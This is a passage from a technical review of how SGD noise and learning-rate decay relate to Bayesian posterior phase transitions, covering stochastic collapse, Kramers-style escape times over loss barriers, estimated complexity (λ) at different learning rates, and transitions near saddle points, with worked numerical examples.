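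Chen, Kunin and colleagues checked the threshold by simulating 10,000 runs at each of 50 noise levels. The share of runs trapped at zero rose abruptly at the predicted noise level.

### Collapse in larger networks

The same calculation applies to each pattern in a two-layer linear network, under assumptions that let the network learn the patterns independently. Let s be a pattern's strength in the training data and ζ² the variance of random noise added to the labels at each step. If s is below ηζ²/2, the network does not learn the pattern. Otherwise the learned strength averages s − ηζ²/2.

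If ηζ²/2 = 0.5, a pattern of strength 1 has a learned strength of 0.5, and a pattern of strength 0.3 has a learned strength of zero. Cutting η tenfold raises these learned strengths to 0.95 and 0.25. The model learns the second pattern only after the cut, so the decay has changed the solution rather than only removing noise around it.

Training for a long time at the high rate makes the weaker pattern harder to recover. Its learned strength typically shrinks exponentially before the rate is cut and grows exponentially afterward. In this example, undoing one step at the high rate takes about eight steps at the low rate, so some weak patterns will not reappear before training ends. This can improve generalization, because many weak patterns in a finite dataset are there by chance.

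Chen, Kunin and colleagues simulated this with eight true patterns and noisy training outputs. They trained the networks for 50,000 steps at a high learning rate, then for 10,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. The networks with more gradient noise ended with lower test loss.

They also looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They discarded neurons with very small weights, counted near-identical neurons as one, and measured the share of independent neurons that remained. After 100,000 steps, this share was usually smaller at higher learning rates. In VGG-16, it fell sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, as though SGD left the extra capacity unused.

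The threshold depends on η/B, so a smaller batch should act like a higher learning rate, but changing the batch size had a less regular effect. Weight decay may have contributed to the learning-rate result, because it also pulls weights towards zero and, over a fixed number of steps, shrinks them more when the rate is higher.

A further experiment cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by 10,000 steps, yet later cuts gave higher final accuracy. The networks also had fewer independent neurons by the time of the later cuts. This is good evidence that a high learning rate can keep simplifying a network after its loss has stopped falling.

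However, Chen, Kunin and colleagues counted the neurons at the moment they cut the rate, so their experiment doesn't show whether duplicate neurons separated afterwards, which is the change that decay would have to cause. Waiting to cut the rate doesn't always help, either. In an ImageNet experiment by You and colleagues, cutting the rate as soon as the loss levelled off gave 75.9% accuracy after 81 epochs, compared with 75.8% after 90.

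### An exact stationary distribution

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved a model in which collapse appears without an approximation near zero. The network predicts an output y from a single input x as vx, where v is a sum of products u_i w_i. This is a diagonal linear network with two layers. Using the continuous approximation to SGD, they found a critical noise level

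η/B = E[xy]/Var[xy]

for positively correlated x and y, where E is the average over examples and Var the variance. Above it, every u_i and w_i is zero with probability 1, and the network learns nothing. The one-weight rule gives the same threshold, with a = 2E[xy] and κ = 4Var[xy].

For example, suppose x is a standard normal variable and y is 0.01x plus noise of variance 1. The critical value of η/B is then about 0.01. With batches of 10, the network does not learn this weak signal at learning rates above about 0.1 but can learn it below that.

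As η/B falls below the critical value, v begins to vary, but its probability density is still highest at zero. Below a third of the critical value, the density at zero vanishes, and the most likely v approaches the best-fitting value as η/B goes to zero. Near the critical value, adding noise reduces the spread of the weights instead of increasing it, because it pushes them closer to zero. Ziyin and colleagues call this *fluctuation inversion*.

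Plain linear regression has no such transition. When a single weight v replaces the products, the learning rate changes the tails of v's distribution but never forces v to zero. The trap at zero arises with products because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, so the gradient's signal and noise both vanish when the two weights are zero.

Multiplying u by a number and dividing w by the same number leaves the prediction v unchanged. A tempered posterior with a flat prior spreads over all these equivalent pairs, but SGD noise drives u² and w² to the same value. SGD therefore ends up on a set of weights that has zero probability under the posterior, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD can approximate a posterior only at small learning rates. Even then, the approximation can hold for v but not for the individual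 weights.

Two later papers extend this work. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) models the collapse of a whole network as a sequence of transitions between its subnetworks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) is somewhat more favourable to the cooling view. In its simulations with noisy labels, the learned strengths approximately followed a Gibbs distribution for a finite time, but the paper suggests that they eventually shrink to a single point.

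### How escape from collapse differs from a posterior transition

Lowering the noise moves both a collapsed network and a posterior from a simple solution to a more complex one with lower loss, but the two transitions have different thresholds. A posterior changes phase when the difference in loss, multiplied by nβ, exceeds the difference in λ log(nβ). The collapse threshold, 2Ba/κ, includes neither λ nor the loss of the better solution.

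The loss −½aw² + ¼bw⁴ has minima that lie a²/(4b) below its value at w = 0. Dividing b by 100 makes these minima a hundred times deeper but doesn't change the collapse threshold. In a posterior, a hundredfold larger difference in loss would move a transition between phases to a much higher temperature.

The posterior also has no trap at w = 0. With a flat prior, its density between the two minima is lowest at zero for any β. A prior centred on zero can move the peak there at high temperatures, but the posterior remains spread out around it, whereas SGD above the threshold puts all its probability on that one point.

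In the linear network, the effects of cooling the posterior and lowering the learning rate can be told apart by measurement. For a squared-error loss ½(v − s)², a tempered posterior determines v to within about 1/√(nβ), so it cannot distinguish patterns weaker than that from zero. Cooling it tenfold lowers this limit by a factor of about 3.2, whereas cutting the learning rate η tenfold lowers the collapse threshold for s by a factor of ten. An experiment with patterns of known strength could therefore show which scaling a network follows, provided each run lasts long enough for the weak patterns to grow.

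A run that escapes from collapse could also pass some of the tests for a single basin, because no barrier separates w = 0 from the minima of the double-well loss. However, on the straight line from zero to a minimum, the loss falls fastest about 58% of the way along, while in a bowl it falls fastest at the start. Weight averaging is a stricter test, because an average of weights stuck at zero is still zero. Averaging recovers much of the benefit of decay in language models, so escape from collapse probably accounts for only a small part of that benefit.

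### Estimated complexity at different learning rates

If a high learning rate keeps networks in simpler solutions, networks trained at higher rates should have a lower λ. Lau and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so the loss alone could not have revealed these differences.

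All three changes raise the SGD temperature, so the result fits a posterior that favours low λ at high temperature. It also fits stochastic collapse, since dead and duplicate neurons leave fewer directions that affect the loss. The result also doesn't show that the final temperature determined λ. Gradient noise nearly disappears when a network fits every example, so the runs may have ended at similar temperatures and differed in λ because of what happened earlier in training.

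The estimates of λ may partly reflect curvature. The usual sampler underestimates the contribution of nearly flat directions to λ, and high learning rates keep networks away from sharp regions. A lower estimate could therefore mean a flatter solution with the same λ. Lau and colleagues validated their method on deep linear networks, where they knew the true values, but had no true values to check against for ResNet-18. They recommend using these estimates only to compare similar models.

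The sweeps also compare separate runs with different settings, so they don't show how λ changes when the learning rate falls within a run. One could test this by saving a checkpoint, continuing one copy at the same rate and another at a lower rate, and comparing their λ estimates. The constant-rate copy is necessary because λ can rise during training without a rate cut, as it did in the toy model of superposition. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most evidence from λ comes from matching changes in the estimate to known events after training, and researchers have not yet predicted a transition in advance.

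Noise in the weights would bias even this comparison. The estimator uses the checkpoint's own loss as its baseline, so the thermal loss of a high-rate checkpoint makes the estimate too small. With 50,000 examples and the usual β = 1/log n, nβ is about 4,600, so an excess loss of 0.01 could lower the estimate by as much as 46. A cooldown would remove this bias and raise the estimated λ even if the solution stayed the same. Averaging the weights of both copies before estimating λ would reduce the bias.

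## Whether training has time to follow the falling temperature

A transition in the posterior only changes which phase is more probable, but to follow it, a training run has to move its weights from one phase to the other. If the loss is higher between the two phases, the run crosses only when noise happens to push it uphill for long enough, which is much rarer at a lower learning rate.

### How long it takes to cross a barrier

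Suppose a run has settled in a basin, and the lowest way out rises by b above the basin's floor. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out the rate of escape in 1940, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reviews its use for SGD. For a single weight with constant noise, the rate per unit of the clock t is about

(√(h_floor h_top)/2π) exp(−b/T)

where h_floor and h_top are the sizes of the curvature at the floor and at the top of the barrier. The formula holds when b is several times T.

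In the earlier example, the posterior switches between the wide and narrow basins at T = 0.0014. The barrier is 0.01 above the floor of the wide basin. With both curvatures equal to 1, η = 0.1 and T = 0.002, the exponential is about 0.007, and a run leaves the wide basin after about 9,300 steps on average. Cutting η tenfold lowers T to 0.0002 and the exponential to about 2 × 10⁻²². Each step is also ten times shorter, so escape takes about 3 × 10²⁴ steps on average.

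Before the learning-rate cut, 55% of the runs in a settled population are in the wide basin. The stationary distribution after the cut has only about 1% there, but the 55% stay in that basin. Their loss still falls because the thermal loss in either basin drops from 0.001 to 0.0001.

Slower cooling lowers the temperature at which a run freezes, but not by much. At the swap temperature, escape from the wide basin takes about 90,000 steps. A run that spends 10,000 steps near each temperature freezes at about T = 0.002, before the swap. With a million steps near each temperature, it freezes at about 0.0011, so a hundred times as much training lowers the freezing temperature by less than half. Huang and Deng compare this freezing to the formation of glass, in which a liquid cools without reaching an ordered state.

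Cooling can still find a good solution if the run reaches the right basin while the temperature is high. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* proves a case of this for losses that are sums of separate pieces, each with a limited number of weights and barriers of limited height. The proof works because the distribution at each temperature is a good starting point for the next. It assumes normally distributed noise and a further condition on how quickly SGD settles. The paper also notes that no schedule can work quickly for every loss function. A narrow basin that becomes favourable only at a low temperature is a hard case, because the run is unlikely to be in it when the barriers become too hard to cross.

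Real gradient noise changes the exponent in the escape rate but does not prevent freezing. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) derives the escape rate for noise proportional to curvature. In its tests on a standard test function, a logistic regression and a small network, the rate fell exponentially as the batch size B increased.

*Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) finds instead that noise near a minimum is proportional to the loss, so the temperature rises as a run climbs. The escape rate then depends on a power of the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier and the loss at the minimum, but that power grows roughly in proportion to B/η. If the loss doubles on the way up and the power is 5, the escape rate contains a factor of 1/32, and a tenfold cut in η lowers that factor to about 10⁻¹⁵. Heavy-tailed noise, in which a few steps are far larger than the rest,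 could be an exception, since a single jump might clear the barrier.

### Escape times in small networks

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) measured escape times directly in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights on data containing two patterns, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty creates a barrier because the first small steps towards a new pattern increase the penalty more than they reduce the error. From a random start, the network learned both patterns in about 10 epochs. When it started with only one pattern learned, it stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other.

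They then varied η tenfold at a fixed batch size of B = 64. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991), as the barrier formula predicts. This is good evidence, but the R² is less decisive than it looks, because the same plot with evenly spaced points would have an R² of about 0.93 even if there were no barrier and the escape time were simply proportional to 1/η. The experiment also does not test the dependence on B.

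The barrier height is a bigger problem. The slope implied a height of 0.15, fifty times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated along the easiest path. They attribute the gap to the many other directions in weight space. But in the standard formula, those directions change the factor in front of the exponential, which shifts the line without changing its slope. Uneven noise could explain the gap if the temperature along the escape path were a fiftieth of the value they assumed.

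Results also conflict on whether a network can gain patterns or only lose them. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites earlier work on linear networks with a weight penalty, in which SGD noise could make a network lose patterns but not regain them. Ersoy and Wiesner's network gained one, so the outcome presumably depends on the data and the form of the noise.

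If their formula is right, cutting the learning rate would keep the network trapped for longer and delay the drop in loss.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, looked for an exponential law using free energy instead of loss. He tested whether the logarithm of the time a transition takes is linear in the change in free energy across it. He first studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later learns to handle new data. Of 500 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their transition times followed the predicted trend, but with a low R². In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the direction of the trend depended on how he detected transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

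These mixed results are weak evidence about barriers, because an escape rate depends on the barrier's height, not on how far the system falls on the other side. Lakkapragada had no way to measure that height and leaves it to future work. Excluding the 332 networks that never grokked could also distort the fit, because it removes the longest waiting times.

### The toy model at a constant learning rate

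Chen and colleagues kept the learning rate and batch size constant in their training runs, and T was 0.000125c. The loss still fell from plateau to plateau over 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps, so a cut in the learning rate cannot have caused these drops. In a set of 30 random seeds, only about a quarter of the runs made a transition.

Some runs went from a square to the pentagon and then to a variant of the pentagon with a positive bias for the input it leaves out. The variant has a loss of 0.0618 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon has the same λ but a lower loss, 0.0482, so by the free-energy formula the posterior favours the hexagon over the variant from about 200 examples onwards. Yet no run moved to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues think this move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

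With c = 1 and curvatures of 1, the barrier formula implies that a run of 225,000 steps would typically cross only barriers lower than about 0.0006. A barrier of 0.002, a tenth of the difference in loss between pentagon and hexagon, would take about 11 billion steps to cross. These numbers are only illustrative, since the real curvatures and noise differ, but they show that a modest barrier would be enough to explain the missing transition.

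Lavie and colleagues had a similar problem with their attention network. The close match between Adam and the posterior, described earlier, depended on excluding training runs that got stuck at poor minima. They explain that the posterior cannot get stuck this way at any temperature above zero.

### What the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis claims

Under the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, each transition in a training run should have a counterpart in the posterior at some sample size n. Posterior transitions need not appear in training, so the missing move to the hexagon does not count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also does not predict when a run will change phase.

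*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the idea to systems that learn by trial and error, replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. It predicts sudden drops in regret accompanied by rises in λ.

The hypothesis is easy to satisfy. If we ignore the constants in the free energy, two phases swap when

n/log n = (rise in λ)/(fall in loss)

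This equation nearly always has a solution when the loss falls and λ rises, so almost any run that improves by becoming more complex will have a Bayesian antecedent. A drop in both loss and λ would be a counterexample.

A transition can also occur between two phases that hold little of the posterior probability. The formula gives a transition between the pentagon and its variant near n = 1,600. By then the hexagon has nearly all the probability and each pentagon has less than a hundred-millionth, so an ordinary sampler would not show the transition.

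A stricter version of the test would require the transitions in a run to follow the order of their critical sample sizes. The path above passes, because its move from square to pentagon has a critical n of about 380. But nβ stayed at 8,000/c throughout the run, which is above both critical values if c is below 5. On this reading, the run passed through the simpler phases because it had not reached its stationary distribution.

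In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a co-author of the toy-model paper, told Filan that there is no rigorous justification for inferring stages of SGD training from posterior transitions. He expects the comparison to work better for two similar solutions, where the next step of training could go either way, than for two that are far apart. Large networks add another difficulty. They learn many things at once, so one part can be stuck on a plateau while the total loss keeps falling.

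### Freezing before the learning rate falls

A run can also freeze at a constant learning rate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with η = 0.05 and batches of 50. At many points during training, they copied the weights and continued training the copy with exact gradients, so that without noise it descended to the bottom of whichever valley it was in. They compared the endpoints by which test images each one misclassified.

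Copies of the network taken early in training ended at different solutions, and later copies reached flatter solutions with lower test loss. Copies taken after a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all made nearly the same mistakes. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than the moment when the network first classified every training image correctly.

They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. The freezing time, measured on the clock t, grew with η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Noisier runs therefore stayed mobile longer, and they ended in flatter valleys.

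Yang and colleagues explain the freezing with a model of two valleys in which noise is proportional to curvature. As training proceeds, the valleys flatten, which lowers their temperature, and the barrier between them grows. If the curvature halves while the barrier doubles, b/T rises fourfold. A rise from 5 to 20, for example, reduces e^(−b/T) from 0.007 to 2 in a billion. Cutting the learning rate fourfold would raise b/T by the same factor.

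In this model, the share of runs in each valley stops changing at freezing, even if cooling continues. At any fixed stage of training, more noise weakens the preference for the flat valley. But more noise also delays freezing until a stage when that preference is stronger. The delay has the larger effect, so more noise leaves a larger share of runs in the flat valley.

Switching to exact gradients is an extreme form of cooling, so the experiment also shows what a sudden learning-rate cut might do. An early cut would commit the run to its current valley, and a cut after the freezing time would come too late to change which valley the run ends in. Neither cut would move the run to a deeper phase.

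The evidence for hops between valleys is weaker. Yang and colleagues found barriers between the endpoints of separate runs, but successive copies from one run could also differ because the run drifted along a single curved valley. Copies that make similar mistakes may still lie in different valleys, since two distant solutions can misclassify the same difficult images.

### Transitions that run downhill

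Many transitions may need no barrier crossing at all. A run can linger near a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in most directions but downward in at least one, and then slide off. Deep linear networks are the clearest case. In a two-layer network that starts with small weights, the learned strength w of a pattern with true strength s follows

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

under exact gradient descent. Starting from w = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at t = 3.5 and one of strength 0.3 at t = 9.5. The loss therefore has a plateau between two drops, with no noise, no barrier and no change in temperature.

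*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* adds gradient noise to this picture. For two layers and clean labels, the variance of the noise in w is proportional to

(η/B) w²(s − w)²

The noise along a pattern is zero before the network starts learning the pattern and zero again once it has learned it. It peaks when w, the strength learned so far, reaches half its final value s, or 0.6s in a four-layer network. In simulations, the noise along each pattern also peaked before the network had fully learned it. The networks learned the patterns in the same order as without noise, but more slowly. The formulas assume that the layers stay balanced and that the patterns do not interact, but the results were qualitatively similar when these assumptions failed.

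At a constant learning rate, learning itself makes the gradient noise rise and fall during each transition. A spike in the noise can be a sign that the network is learning something, but it does not show that temperature caused the change.

The paper also discusses the *golden path* hypothesis that, when every batch contains new data, noise merely keeps a run off the path that exact gradient descent would follow. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, convolutional networks and transformers that switched from high to low noise converged to the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout. If this holds generally, cutting the learning rate returns a run to the path it would have followed without the noise.

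Temperature has only a small effect on how long a run takes to leave an ordinary saddle. If the loss curves downward with curvature a, noise starts the run off and the slope then carries it away exponentially. The time needed to travel a distance δ is about

(1/2a) log(aδ²/T)

With a = δ = 1, this time is 3.1 at T = 0.002 and 4.3 at T = 0.0002, or 31 steps at η = 0.1 and 430 steps at η = 0.01. Cutting η tenfold therefore slows the departure about fourteenfold, mostly because each step is shorter. The same cut slowed the barrier crossing by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

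A learning-rate cut can cause a transition only if noise was holding the training run back. Noise can do this through stochastic collapse, for example, where it traps weights at zero. It can also create an entropic force that pushes the run towards wider parts of a valley, which can hold the run in place even though the loss slopes downhill all the way.

In a valley with ten wall directions of equal curvature a, all at temperature T, the effective loss along the floor is f + 5T log a, where f is the height of the floor. Suppose f falls by 0.01 over a first stretch and by 0.03 over a second, while log a rises by 2 over each. The effective loss changes by −0.04 + 20T between the two ends, so the posterior favours the deep, narrow end below about T = 0.002. But the change over the first stretch is −0.01 + 10T, which is uphill until T falls below 0.001. Unless noise carries it over that rise,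 a run that starts at the wide end stays there until T falls below 0.001, half the posterior's transition temperature.

Here cooling causes the run to change phase, and the loss drops soon after the cut. Heating would not reverse the change at the same temperature, because the second stretch keeps the run at the narrow end until T exceeds 0.003, where −0.03 + 10T becomes positive. This is a form of hysteresis. The GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues showed no clear sign of it, but they covered only a fourfold range of learning rates.
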